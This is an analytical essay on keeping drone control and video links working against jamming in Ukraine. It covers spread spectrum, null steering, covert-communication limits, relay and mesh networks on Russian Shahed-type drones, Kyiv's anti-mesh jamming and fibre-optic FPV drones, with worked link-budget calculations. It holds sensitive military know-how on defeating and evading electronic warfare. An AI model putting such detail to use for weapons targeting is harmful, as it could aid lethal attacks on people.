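The same dish might not improve the video, because the jammer in the example is directly behind the drone, and a dish pointed at the drone amplifies both signals equally. If the jammer were well off to one side, the dish would pick up much less of the jamming. Cutting the J/S by a factor of 18 would restore live video, so a smaller antenna might be enough. The operator could also move sideways to change the angle, if the terrain and the enemy allowed it.

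Null steering blocks the jammer's signal. The receiver has several small antennas, and the jamming reaches each of them at a slightly different moment. The electronics use these differences to work out where the jamming comes from and combine the antennas' signals so that the jamming cancels out. This creates a blind spot, or null, in that direction. In theory, an array can block one fewer jammer than it has antennas, so four antennas could block three jammers.

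On large aircraft, null steering typically reduces jamming by 20 to 60 dB, according to Ghashghai. In the worked example, the drone receives its orders from behind and the jamming from ahead, so the two are easy to separate. A 20 dB reduction would raise the uplink to 50 kilobits per second, ten times what steering commands need. On the ground, null steering has the same problem as the dish, because a null aimed at a jammer directly behind the drone would also block the drone's signal.

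Sources disagree about whether small drones can carry this equipment. Sharifi and colleagues consider antenna arrays too large for small drones and say they use too much power. The large arrays in Ghashghai's 2004 study support this view. One with 250 elements weighed about 20 kilograms, more than ten times the payload of an FPV drone.

Smaller arrays have become much lighter since then. Russian drones and glide bombs use an array called Kometa, and Militarnyi's *Kometa challenge for Ukrainian EW* reports that the newest version weighs 60 grams. The Insider found Russian customs records that listed one model's antenna elements at $7 each, although the electronics cost extra. Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026) reports a version with 16 elements, which can resist more jamming.

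Kometa protects satellite navigation but does nothing for the operator's link. Protecting navigation is also easier in one respect than protecting that link, because navigation satellites are high in the sky while most jammers are on the ground. An operator and a jammer may both be near the horizon. Kometa does show that the basic technique can fit on a small drone without adding much weight.

Some data radios that a small drone can carry also use more than one antenna. Silvus Technologies lists radios weighing from 137 grams to about 1.3 kilograms. Its larger models transmit up to 20 watts and can combine several antennas to reach the equivalent of 80 watts toward the receiver. With such a radio, the operator in the example would have an uplink of 40 kilobits per second. A drone could send a stronger video signal in the same way, but this would use more of its battery.

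Price may be a bigger obstacle than weight. Kyle Woo of Zone 5 Technologies, which makes drones, told Tuddenham that a military data link costs far more than the Wi-Fi chip in a consumer drone. Each new component also needs testing with the rest of the drone. Some of the cost is for software. Motorola Solutions' *Silvus Unveils StreamCaster MINI 5200 Tactical MANET Radio* describes a small radio whose resistance to jamming is part of a separately licensed package. Software can become cheaper with scale, but the maker has little reason to cut the price while armies are willing to pay it.

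Expensive, heavy equipment can keep a link working under very powerful jamming. Ghashghai estimates that spreading, null steering and a 512-element antenna would together give about 90 dB of protection, a factor of a billion. That would be enough for long-range links even against a 250-kilowatt jammer with a directional antenna, and Ghashghai concludes that the problems appear "solvable, but at a cost". The estimate assumes aircraft at an altitude of 20 kilometres and jammers only on the ground, which is a much easier case than a small drone flying between trees.

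This weakens the second premise as a claim about what is physically possible, but the premise may still hold because of cost. Judging how well cheaper improvements have worked in Ukraine requires field evidence.

### Links that are hard to detect

A link is harder to jam if the enemy doesn't notice it. Armies call this property low probability of intercept. It also protects people, because an enemy who detects a transmission can often locate the sender and fire at them.

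The simplest detector measures the total energy in a band over a period of time and checks whether it exceeds the usual noise. Ghashghai calculates that a detector listening to a 1-megahertz band for ten seconds could pick up a signal about 30 times weaker than if the transmission lasted only a hundredth of a second. Spreading the signal over a wider band also makes it harder to detect, because the detector takes in more noise. Live video is easier to detect on both counts because it goes on for minutes and needs a high data rate. In Ghashghai's model, an enemy could detect a link carrying about 1 megabit per second from more than 100 kilometres away, even if the sender's antenna directed little power towards the listener.

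Hiding a link often conflicts with protecting it from jamming. Extra power helps the signal get through but makes the sender easier to find. Null steering resists jamming but doesn't make the sender harder to find, because it changes only how the receiver picks up signals.

There is a mathematical limit to how much a sender can hide. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, consider a sender, Alice, who wants to reach a receiver, Bob, without a listener, Willie, noticing. All the channels have random background noise. Willie can make two kinds of mistake:

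- a false alarm, with probability α, when he thinks Alice is transmitting but she isn't
- a miss, with probability β, when she is transmitting and he doesn't notice.

If Willie only guesses, α + β equals 1. Alice wants to keep the sum at or above 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that she chooses. The theorem says that the number of bits she can reliably hide is at most:

Hidden bits = c × √n

Here n is the number of chances to send a symbol, which is twice the bandwidth times the time. The constant c depends on ε and on how noisy Bob's and Willie's channels are. Alice and Bob also need to share a secret code in advance.

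The square root comes from averaging. When Willie averages n samples, the random variation in his average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so he can detect a weaker signal as n grows. Alice therefore has to reduce her power in the same proportion. At very low power, the number of bits Bob gets from each symbol is proportional to the power, so the total over n symbols grows only as √n. If Alice sends faster than this, then over a long enough time either Willie is almost certain to detect her or Bob can't decode the message reliably.

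So if Alice transmits for 100 times as long, she can hide only ten times as many bits. Her average rate falls towards zero the longer she continues. Spread spectrum follows the same law, so using 100 times the bandwidth also hides only ten times as many bits.

Suppose that a drone link uses 20 megahertz, that ε is 0.1, and that Willie hears Alice as clearly as Bob does. Under the power limit in the proof, Alice could hide a 256-bit order in about 0.04 seconds, but she would need more than four hours to hide a 20-kilobyte picture and could not hide live video.

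These times depend heavily on how well Willie can hear. If Alice's signal is 100 times weaker at Willie's receiver than at Bob's, sending the picture takes about 1.5 seconds. Distance or a narrow beam aimed at Bob can produce such a difference. Even then, Alice can't keep sending pictures at that rate, because the law applies to everything she sends while Willie is listening.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, proved the same scaling for a wider class of channels and worked out the exact constants. The law has exceptions. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) explains that Alice can keep up a steady rate if Willie is unsure how much background noise to expect. This is realistic on a battlefield, where radios and jammers constantly change the noise. The theorem is therefore a reason to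 be wary of long transmissions, but it doesn't predict exactly how any particular radio will perform.

Modern combat aircraft rely on narrow beams to communicate. American F-35 fighters share sensor data with one another over the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL). According to Shephard Media's *MADL becomes a universal translator*, the link uses frequencies between 12 and 18 gigahertz, where a small antenna can form a narrow beam and aim it at the receiving aircraft. An enemy outside the beam is less likely to detect the signal.

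Northrop Grumman (2013) announced the first successful MADL connection between two F-35s in flight, after eight years of development. The company said the link was reliable and had several times the required range. The test shows that stealth aircraft can exchange a lot of data over directional links, but the announcement gives no results against jammers or enemy listeners.

Small drones would find this hard to do. Two aircraft at high altitude can point their beams at each other and away from the ground. Ghashghai calculates that even at an altitude of 6 kilometres, aircraft would need beams less than 3 degrees wide to keep them off the ground at ranges of up to 250 kilometres. An FPV drone a few metres above a field has enemy soldiers in almost every direction, including ahead.

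Laser links have even narrower beams and are very hard to jam, but clouds and rain block them. Ghashghai considered them the most robust option above about 12 kilometres, where there are few clouds. They are much less useful to a drone that has to fly low to find its target.

### The jammer as a target

A jammer has to transmit, and anyone who can receive its signal can try to locate it. In the worked example, the jamming signal reaches the drone 4,000 times as strong as the operator's commands. Two receivers in different places can each measure the direction of the jamming signal, and the jammer is where lines drawn in those directions cross. At 10 kilometres, an error of one degree puts a receiver's line off by about 175 metres. That is too inaccurate to hit the jammer with a single shell, but accurate enough to send a drone to look for it.

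Some weapons home in on radio transmissions by themselves, so a jammer that cuts their data link can't stop them, and its signal may even guide them to it. Under the American directive, such a weapon is semi-autonomous if a person sends it against one jammer that has already been located, and autonomous if it attacks whatever jammer it detects.

The operator's transmitter faces the same danger. *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, a textbook chapter, lists weapons that home in on radio signals among the threats to drone links. But the operator can send a short order in a fraction of a second and then go silent, while a barrage jammer has to keep transmitting to keep the link blocked. An operator who steers continuously loses most of that advantage.

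Jamming crews can reduce the risk by moving often, transmitting only when they detect a drone, or placing the antenna some distance from themselves. Ghashghai assumed that an air force could find and destroy stationary jammers, and treated mobile ones as the main threat. An army that loses a cheap jammer can also switch on another. Receivers that only listen are harder to locate because they emit no signal to follow.

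Jamming a wide area for hours exposes the crew to attack. The crew also generally can't intercept or locate a link while jamming it, and their noise can disrupt their own army's radios. They therefore have reason to jam in short bursts, and a picture and an order can get through a gap of a few seconds between bursts.

They do much less to help a drone in its final dive. A small jammer on a tank may need to transmit for only ten or twenty seconds, until the drone has missed or crashed. Nobody is likely to find and destroy it in that time.

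## Radio, relay and mesh links in Ukraine

Jammers have brought down very large numbers of drones in Ukraine since 2022. Yet in October 2026, *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk 2026) described Russian operators using live video and radio to guide long-range attack drones onto targets in Kyiv. Capable enemies do cut links, as the first premise states, but each side has also kept finding affordable ways to restore them.

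### How many drones jamming brings down

The published figures don't form a consistent series, because they cover different kinds of drone and often count jamming together with gunfire, accidents and bad weather.

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, is the main source for 2022. Jack Watling, who co-wrote it, wrote in The Spectator that Ukraine had lost 90% of the drones it flew before July, mainly to electronic warfare. Quadcopters (drones with four propellers) lasted three flights on average and fixed-wing drones six. If the risk was the same on every flight, about one in three quadcopter flights and one in six fixed-wing flights ended in a loss. The 90% figure is much higher than these rates because it covers a fleet's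 losses over several months. It also includes drones whose navigation or sensors failed under jamming, though the operator's link may still have worked.

The usual figure for Ukrainian drone losses in 2023 is 10,000 a month, from a second RUSI report. According to UAS Vision, a trade website, it came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers whom RUSI interviewed that spring. Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia* adds that the figure includes losses to both jamming and other anti-drone weapons. In August, the head of Ukraine's state communications service, Yuri Shchyhol, gave a much lower count of 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, or about 1,300 a month. RUSI's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) does not settle whether the think tank overstated the losses or officials played them down. Shchyhol's count may be lower partly because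 it covered only reconnaissance drones.

Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews, estimates that Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. The 2024 figure is no higher than RUSI's estimate of monthly losses a year earlier, so the two probably count different things. The jump in 2025 also makes total losses a poor guide to jamming, because at a constant loss rate Ukraine would have lost 20 times as many drones by flying 20 times as many.

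Only Jajcay's figures, from one Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025, clearly separate jamming from other causes of failure. Electronic warfare caused 31% of sorties to fail, and other causes accounted for a further 26%. Even these figures depend on the crew's judgement of why the video broke up.

The available evidence for 2026 is descriptive and gives no percentages. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen reports from a January visit to a Ukrainian military drone workshop that Russian jamming had not broken the control links of Ukraine's small drones, but that video remained "an acute vulnerability for both sides". Any loss rate for radio drones in 2026 would be hard to compare with earlier ones, because many pilots in the most heavily jammed areas now fly drones controlled through fibre-optic cable instead.

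*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that the accuracy of Excalibur artillery shells fell from 70% to 6% under jamming at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Excalibur steers by GPS and nobody controls it in flight, so the jamming denied it navigation rather than a link to an operator.

### New frequencies and hopping radios

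The contest began with small commercial quadcopters that Ukrainian soldiers used to spot Russian columns. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Russia deployed truck-mounted jammers in 2022, and Ukrainian teams responded with signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries. By autumn their drones could fly 10.5 kilometres out. During 2023, jammers shrank from multi-ton vehicles to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms, and listening units identified the drones' frequencies so that crews could jam those frequencies specifically.

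The simplest response to a jammer on one frequency is to use another. According to Molloy, control links in 2023 mainly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Covering this new range would spread a jammer's power about 19 times as thinly as covering everything from 868 to 915 megahertz. Both armies therefore needed many more jammers, and Molloy found persistent gaps in coverage along the front.

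A new frequency band stays useful only until the enemy captures a drone or picks up its signal. Analogue video signals were easy to pick up. One of Molloy's interviewees explained that anyone with a portable receiver on the right frequency could watch the pilot's video and see where the drone was going. Digital video with frequency hopping is much harder to intercept.

Hopping radios also change frequency automatically. Schwennesen describes two Ukrainian programs, MILELRS and MILBETA, military versions of free software for hobby drones. They warn the pilot of jamming, switch channels and can combine several receivers on one drone. Schwennesen calls them "remarkably resistant". An enemy who worked out the hopping pattern could in theory imitate the signal, but Russian crews seemed much better at flooding a band with noise. Schwennesen gives no failure rates, and the claims come from a visit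 to engineers with an interest in the equipment. The claims are consistent with the physics, since steering commands carry so little data that they can tolerate a lot of noise.

Video has no such margin, so Russian jammers concentrate on it. They scan a wide range of frequencies from high ground well behind the front. Ukrainian teams have moved some video above 7 gigahertz, or hidden it among satellite signals at even higher frequencies. Digital video resists interference better than analogue but has a longer delay. Schwennesen writes that the difference between a 20 and a 100 millisecond delay can decide whether an FPV drone hits, and that most frontline teams had therefore kept analogue video. Molloy's interviewees describe a broader move to digital, so practice probably varies between units.

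### Relay drones

A drone that flies behind a hill or drops to treetop height can lose its radio link, and changing frequency does little to help. Both sides therefore use relay drones, which keep a clear line of sight to the operator and the attack drone and pass signals between them.

The benefit comes from height. Over smooth ground, two antennas can be in line of sight up to a distance of about:

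Distance in kilometres = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antennas in metres. An operator's antenna 2 metres up and a drone at 5 metres can be in line of sight at about 15 kilometres apart, though trees or buildings usually reduce that distance a good deal. A relay at 1,000 metres can be in line of sight of the same operator from about 135 kilometres away.

Relays also help against jamming, but they improve the command link more than the video link. In the worked example from the previous section, a 10-watt jammer is 500 metres from the drone and the operator is 10 kilometres away. If a 1-watt relay is placed one kilometre from the drone, on the operator's side, its commands reach the drone 100 times as strong as those sent directly by the operator. The uplink rises from 500 bits per second to 50 kilobits per second, enough for steering. Video gains much less because the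 relay is only 1.5 kilometres from the jammer. The link from the drone to the relay carries about 450 kilobits per second, compared with 220 for the direct link to the operator, but this is still only a ninth of what live video needs.

Kostiuk and colleagues report that drones relaying signals to Ukrainian ground robots are also easy to detect because of their height, and that shooting one down can cut off everything that depends on it. Russian developers have responded by connecting some repeater drones to their operators by fibre-optic cable. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) credits this with extending the reach of other drones to as much as 60 kilometres. The cable protects the link between operator and repeater, but the repeater still communicates with the other drones by radio.

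### Mobile-phone networks and motherships

A mobile-phone network provides ready-made relays, and the defender can't jam it without hurting its own civilians and soldiers. Molloy reports that a growing number of drones carry SIM cards from the Ukrainian providers Kyivstar and Vodafone, so that operators can fly them or correct their aim over mobile internet. Ukrainian engineers also use mobile networks on Russian territory this way, and Schwennesen cites Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's covert drone attack deep inside Russia in June 2025, as an example.

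It's less clear how much control these networks give over the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed one-way attack drone. *Networking the Shahed*, a study of wreckage, footage and leaked documents by the newsletter Luftlage, finds mobile antennas on nearly all recent Geran-2s but no evidence that anyone has steered them continuously over mobile networks. The drones may use phone masts to work out their position when satellite navigation fails, and probably send back their speed and altitude. Leaked factory documents suggest that by 2024 Russia was also exploring having them send still pictures. Stills could be enough for approving some targets. A phone company can block suspicious SIM cards or switch off masts, but switching off masts also cuts off its own customers.

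Motherships shorten the radio path by carrying FPV drones close to the target before releasing them. Russia often uses the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, as the mothership. Molloy describes one tactic in which the Molniya lands or is disabled by jamming at the release point. Jamming the carrier at that stage does not stop the smaller drone, which continues on its own link.

According to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), these carriers extended the reach of tactical drones beyond 25 kilometres. Russian forces have since tried larger carriers, including the Gerbera, a foam drone also used as a decoy. The released drone still needs a link through the carrier or another network. A single hit on the carrier can also destroy everything on board. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a general shift in Ukraine's defences from jamming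 long-range drones to detecting and shooting them down.

### How a mesh network survives jamming

An ordinary relay chain fails when one relay fails. In a mesh network, every drone's modem can forward traffic for the others, so data can take another route if a connection fails. The modems regularly exchange short messages that show which neighbours are within reach and how good each connection is, and they use this information to route the attack drone's video back to the operator. A drone that has lost its direct connection to the operator can remain under control as long as it can reach another drone that still has a route.

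A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose a signal has to pass through four stages, and jamming or gunfire knocks out each relay independently with the same probability. A chain has one relay at each stage, while the mesh has three, each of which can reach any relay at the next stage.

| Chance of losing each relay | Chance that the chain works | Chance that the mesh works |
|---|---|---|
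| 20% | 41% | 97% |
| 50% | 6% | 59% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 6% |

Jamming a few relays has little effect on the mesh because the signal stops only if all three relays at one stage fail. But the mesh's advantage shrinks quickly when the defender can disable most of the relays.

The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that a Shahed network keeps transmitting even if Ukraine shoots down up to 80% of the drones. In the model, a mesh of 12 relays would almost never survive such losses, but one with 17 relays at each stage, or 68 altogether, would work 91% of the time. Russia sends hundreds of drones in a large attack, so it could field that many relays if enough of the drones carried modems and were in the right places. ISW considered the need to keep many equipped drones in the air at once a serious limit on the method.

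A defender only has to block every route to the one drone that is about to attack. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* therefore goes too far the other way when it states that jamming a few drones isn't enough and that a defender has to jam all of them. The mesh can route around a lost relay, but not around the attacking drone's own receiver. The model also assumes that losses are independent, but a powerful jammer can affect several neighbouring drones at the same time.

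Longer routes also reduce video quality. A single radio on one frequency can't receive and forward data at the same time, so one relay roughly halves the data rate, and each additional hop can reduce it further. Extra radios on other frequencies help, and IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* reports that Russian drones carry several modems each. Every hop also adds delay. If each one added 30 milliseconds, five would add 150, slightly more than the civilian limit of 140 for live piloting.

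### Mesh-controlled Gerans

Most Gerans still fly to preset coordinates with nobody controlling them, according to Nordsint. The newer versions have a camera and a mesh modem, so an operator can look for a target, change course and steer the drone into it.

Luftlage traces the technology to Gerberas that Russia equipped for reconnaissance in 2025, and finds the same type of modem on Geran-2s by the middle of that year. OSMP (2025), an online archive of munitions photographs, shows a modem from a downed Gerbera labelled as an ordinary industrial Wi-Fi device. Ukrainian military analysts identified it as the XK-F358, a mesh modem made by the Chinese company Shenzhen Xingkai Technology. Militarnyi's *Russians Supplied with Chinese Radio Modems for Geran-5 Kamikaze Drones* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence later found the same model in the Geran-5, a faster jet-powered drone.

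The modem splits its data across many narrow frequency bands and adds redundancy, so it can recover data lost to interference on some of them. Early models worked between 1,300 and 1,500 megahertz. According to dev.ua, the modems transmit at 10 or 20 watts and can reach another modem 100 kilometres away or more.

Russia soon began to change frequencies here as well. In November 2025, *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control* (Haladei, 2025) reported that captured Shaheds contained modems from a second manufacturer that used other bands. Its source was Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, who has advised the defence minister and the president. Molniyas received smaller modems with two 5-watt channels. UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones* quotes Beskrestnov's view that the Russians also kept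 an analogue video transmitter on board to confuse Ukrainian jamming crews.

Mesh control spread faster after Russian forces lost access to Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026. At first, different types of drone could not always share a network. In August, Euromaidan Press' *For first time, Russia merged two separate drone types* reported that operators had controlled Molniya drones through Gerbera drones acting as relays, which a licensing restriction in the modems had previously prevented. A modified Molniya can now also act as a relay, so Russia doesn't have to use expensive reconnaissance drones for this.

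Reported ranges vary widely. Luftlage places a strike on a Turkish ship at Odesa in December 2025 about 70 kilometres from Russian-held territory, and two strikes in footage from the same month about 140 kilometres from the Russian or Belarusian border. In September 2026, dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km* described a study by the Kyiv think tank KI Insights that put the range at 150 to 175 kilometres, about double the year before. One of the study's examples was a strike on 17 July 2026 against a gas condensate plant in Poltava region, about 125 kilometres from Russian-controlled territory. Luftlage's 140-kilometre strikes fit poorly with the claim that the range doubled. A mesh has no single maximum range, because the distance depends on how many relays are in the air and where the ground stations are.

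Some of those stations may be in Belarus. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in December 2025 that Russia had put control or relay equipment on the roofs of apartment buildings near the border. From an antenna 30 metres up, the line of sight to a drone at 2,000 metres extends about 205 kilometres. Kyiv is well within that distance, although the signal would also have to be strong enough. In April 2026, NV's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks* listed Kyiv, Poltava, Dnipro, Kryvyi Rih, Odesa and Mykolaiv as within reach.

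Operators have used the links to attack moving targets, whose positions they could not have programmed before launch. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) describes attacks on trains in October 2025. On 1 February 2026, four Shaheds hit a bus carrying miners near Ternivka, about 65 kilometres behind the front, and killed at least 12 people. ISW cites Beskrestnov's assessment that operators controlled the drones through a mesh. KI Insights nevertheless considers the method better suited to fixed targets, because the delay makes it difficult to steer precisely onto a fast-moving one.

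### Jamming the mesh over Kyiv

*Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026) reported in early November 2026 that Ukraine had set up a large jamming system in Kyiv against remotely controlled Shaheds. By December, UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* described two "domes" over the city, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control. Beskrestnov said they were blocking drones that depended on either, although drones that chose targets with onboard systems still got through.

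A city is a good place to jam a mesh. Jammers can draw on mains power and stay in position, and attack drones have to come to them. A drone high above the rooftops also has a clear line of sight to many jammers at once. If its nearest neighbour transmits 10 watts from 20 kilometres away, and ten 100-watt jammers are each 5 kilometres away, the jamming would, in free space, reach the drone 1,600 times as strong as the neighbour's signal. With the 10 dB margin used earlier, even a radio that could spread its signal over the full 200 megahertz from 1,300 to 1,500 megahertz could carry only 12.5 kilobits per second.

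That is far too little for live video, but at the same rate a 20-kilobyte picture would take about 13 seconds to send and an order to attack would take a fiftieth of a second. In practice the jamming affects the two directions differently, because the neighbour's receiver, which has to pick up the drone's picture, may be outside the city. A modem designed to send video may also lose its connection long before the signal gets this weak. So dense jamming can end remote piloting even though a human decision might still reach the drone.

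Russia may already have tried to shorten the last hop to the drone. A month before the new system appeared, NV's *Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv* (2026) reported Beskrestnov's warning that Russia might have hidden mesh repeaters inside the city. A repeater 2 kilometres from the drone would deliver a signal 100 times as strong as an equally powerful one 20 kilometres away, but it would have to transmit from inside a city where defenders were looking for it.

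The reports of success over Kyiv come mainly from Beskrestnov, an adviser to the government that built the system. No published figures compare how many drones lost their links before and after the system came into use. Russia could also still move its modems to frequencies that the jammers don't cover. The reports are reasonable evidence that a defender can break mesh control over one very important city for some weeks, but not that Ukraine could do the same along a front of more than a thousand kilometres.

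### Gaps in place and time

Jamming in Ukraine comes closest to permanent denial in small areas. A jammer on a vehicle can reliably block many cheap radios during the last few hundred metres of an attack, and a capital can have enough fixed jammers to cover the sky above it. Elsewhere, coverage has been uneven, even with plenty of equipment. RUSI estimated in 2023 that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, but Ukrainian forces still flew many drones there.

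Jamming coverage has gaps partly because jamming can disrupt friendly networks. Kostiuk and colleagues report that jamming crews often have to coordinate with nearby units, sometimes down to platoon level. Armies also open gaps in the enemy's coverage by attacking its jammers. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes how Russia's Rubicon Centre, an elite drone organisation, hunts Ukrainian jammers and drone crews.

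Gaps in time come from how quickly each side changes its equipment. New bands, frequency-hopping radios, relays and mesh modems restored links that jamming or distance had broken, and the other side then looked for the new frequencies or shot at the relays. Kostiuk and colleagues note that tactical lessons about drones and jamming can go out of date within weeks. A unit whose radios are a few months old may therefore be unable to fly drones at all in a sector while a better-equipped unit nearby still can.

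The evidence for this pattern is stronger than the evidence for any single number. Many reports about mesh networks come from Beskrestnov, who has an interest both in warning about Russian progress and in showing that Ukraine can respond. Russian units publicize their successful strikes, which reveal little about the drones that lost contact on the way. Photographs of captured modems and footage that analysts can geolocate are harder to dispute than a claimed maximum range or loss rate.

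The V2U, a Russian attack drone, also suggests that jamming does not push development in only one direction. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that intercepted V2Us had no equipment for operator control and appeared to select targets by themselves. In February 2026, Beskrestnov showed a mesh modem from a V2U that operated at 1,600 to 1,800 megahertz. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* explains that such modems can carry traffic between drones and commands from an operator. Russia therefore added a radio link to a weapon that could already fly without one, though perhaps mainly so that the drones could coordinate with one another.

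The first premise is therefore true at particular places and moments, but much less so across a whole front or flight. The second is even weaker for weapons that need only an occasional picture and a short order, because they can wait for a gap in the jamming or send their data before they reach the jammer. It remains strong for a cheap FPV drone that needs continuous video in its final seconds, when there may be no time to find another frequency or route.

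## Drones flown by fibre-optic cable

A cheap FPV drone that needs live video in its last few seconds is the hardest case for a radio link. Since 2024 both armies have flown more and more of these drones by cable. The drone unwinds a very thin glass fibre that carries the pilot's commands out and the camera's picture back. With no radio link to jam, the pilot can watch and steer until impact. Cable-flown drones are the clearest counterexample to the premise that no affordable link will survive.

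### How the cable works

A fibre-optic FPV drone has a spool of fibre and a media converter in place of radio modules and antennas, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) explains. A laser in the converter's optical transceiver turns the camera's signal into pulses of infrared light, and a light sensor at the operator's end turns them back. Commands travel the other way, usually at a different wavelength, so a single strand can carry both. A layer of slightly different glass around the fibre's core reflects the light back inward.

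Light takes about 0.1 milliseconds to travel 20 kilometres through glass, so the cable uses almost none of the 140 milliseconds of delay that ETSI's standard allows for live piloting. A basic 100-megabit converter could carry 25 times the video rate in that standard. Good telecom fibre loses about 0.2 dB per kilometre, so a tenth of the light is left after 50 kilometres, which is plenty for a long-distance transceiver.

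The drone carries the spool and lays the fibre as it flies, so it doesn't have to drag the cable through trees. Braszko (2025) writes in *Fiber Optic Drones*, an article for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, that fast drones can release cable without tangling it, even in forests. The link doesn't need a line of sight, so a pilot can fly the drone into a bunker or a tunnel where a radio drone would lose contact.

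The drone also gives off no radio signal that would reveal it. Soldiers who pick up an ordinary FPV drone's video can switch on a jammer or take cover, but a fibre-optic drone sends its video through the cable. Its electronics still produce faint radio noise, and Braszko mentions a small leak near the operator's controller, but both are very hard to detect. In *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman 2025), the commander of the Azov brigade's drone battalion, call sign Yas, recalls that some early models still transmitted a radio signal, which crews had to switch off themselves because the manufacturers didn't understand the problem.

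The better picture also helps operators choose targets. According to Braszko, they can more easily tell an inflatable decoy from a real vehicle. They can also land the drone beside a road, stop its motors and take off again when a vehicle approaches. Trucks that nobody has seen before launch are one of the strongest cases for letting software choose targets, but with a cable a person can choose a truck when it comes down the road.

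### How widely the armies use it

Altman writes that Russia's first fibre-optic FPV drones appeared in the spring of 2024 and that Ukraine quickly followed. Sutea (2026) reports in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* that the drones first appeared in large numbers that August, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. The Ukrainian force there depended on a single supply route, from Sumy to Sudzha. Euromaidan Press reports that in early 2025 Rubicon's fibre-optic drones damaged or destroyed hundreds of trucks and other vehicles within a few weeks. Ukrainian forces withdrew in March, having lost 25% more vehicles in Kursk than Russia, by Sutea's count.

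Kursk suited fibre-optic drones unusually well because the targets had to use one road and the Russian crews knew where it was. Sutea finds that a disproportionate share of Russian fibre-optic attacks took place there, but the evidence is videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish, which probably include few misses. The drones clearly made the Ukrainian position harder to supply, but it is less certain how much of the retreat they caused, since Russian troops were counterattacking at the same time.

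Afterwards Russia moved its Kursk drone units to the Pokrovsk front, according to The Dispatch, and fibre-optic drones spread along the rest of the front line. Estimates of how common they are range from under 5% to 90%, mostly because the estimates are shares of different things. The highest comes from a Ukrainian drone operator in Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026). The most recent is in Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026).

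| Reported | Share on fibre | Share of what | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Under 5% | Drones of the Azov brigade's drone battalion | Its commander, Yas, to Altman |
| January 2026 | At most 15% | All drones along the whole front | Serhii Melnyk of Ukraine's 69th centre, to Ukrainska Pravda |
| 2026 | 60% | Russian FPV drones in "certain key sectors" | Tatarigami, founder of the Ukrainian group Frontelligence Insight, in Euromaidan Press |
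| May 2026 | 90% | Russian attack drones in one combat area in Kharkiv region | Serhii Lavrentiev, a Ukrainian drone operator, in Gwara Media |
| September 2026 | 70%, up from about a fifth | Drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses | Vivdych |

Melnyk's 15% covers both quiet and busy sectors and all kinds of drone, including those that only carry cameras. Purchases suggest this is about right for Ukraine. The Defence Ministry counted 374,000 fibre-optic drones delivered through its procurement agency in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is about 31,000 a month, or just under 16% of the 200,000 drones a month that Molloy estimates Ukraine used that year. The true share could be higher, because the count leaves out drones that volunteers and units bought themselves, or lower, because Molloy's figure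 is a minimum.

Deliveries then rose steeply. In less than four months of 2026, the ministry received more than 92% as many drones as in all of 2025, or at least 86,000 a month. The National Guard's rise to 70% fits this trend, although the Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces and may not be typical. Its earlier figures probably understate how much its units wanted fibre-optic drones, since Yas attributed Azov's tiny share to waiting lists of two to three months at the good manufacturers.

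Tatarigami's 60% figure needs the most care. It covers key sectors, but Euromaidan Press also makes the broader claim that most of Russia's FPV drones now use cable. Trade data from The Washington Post, cited in the same article, put Chinese fibre shipments to Russia at 328,000 miles (about 528,000 kilometres) in August 2025, enough for roughly 26,000 spools of 20 kilometres. Russian crews now launch 10,000 FPV drones a day, so at that rate the month's shipments would have lasted less than three days if every drone had used a spool. Shipments may have grown since, and the data may not include ready-wound spools, but the data still make it unlikely that nearly all Russian FPV drones used cable in 2025.

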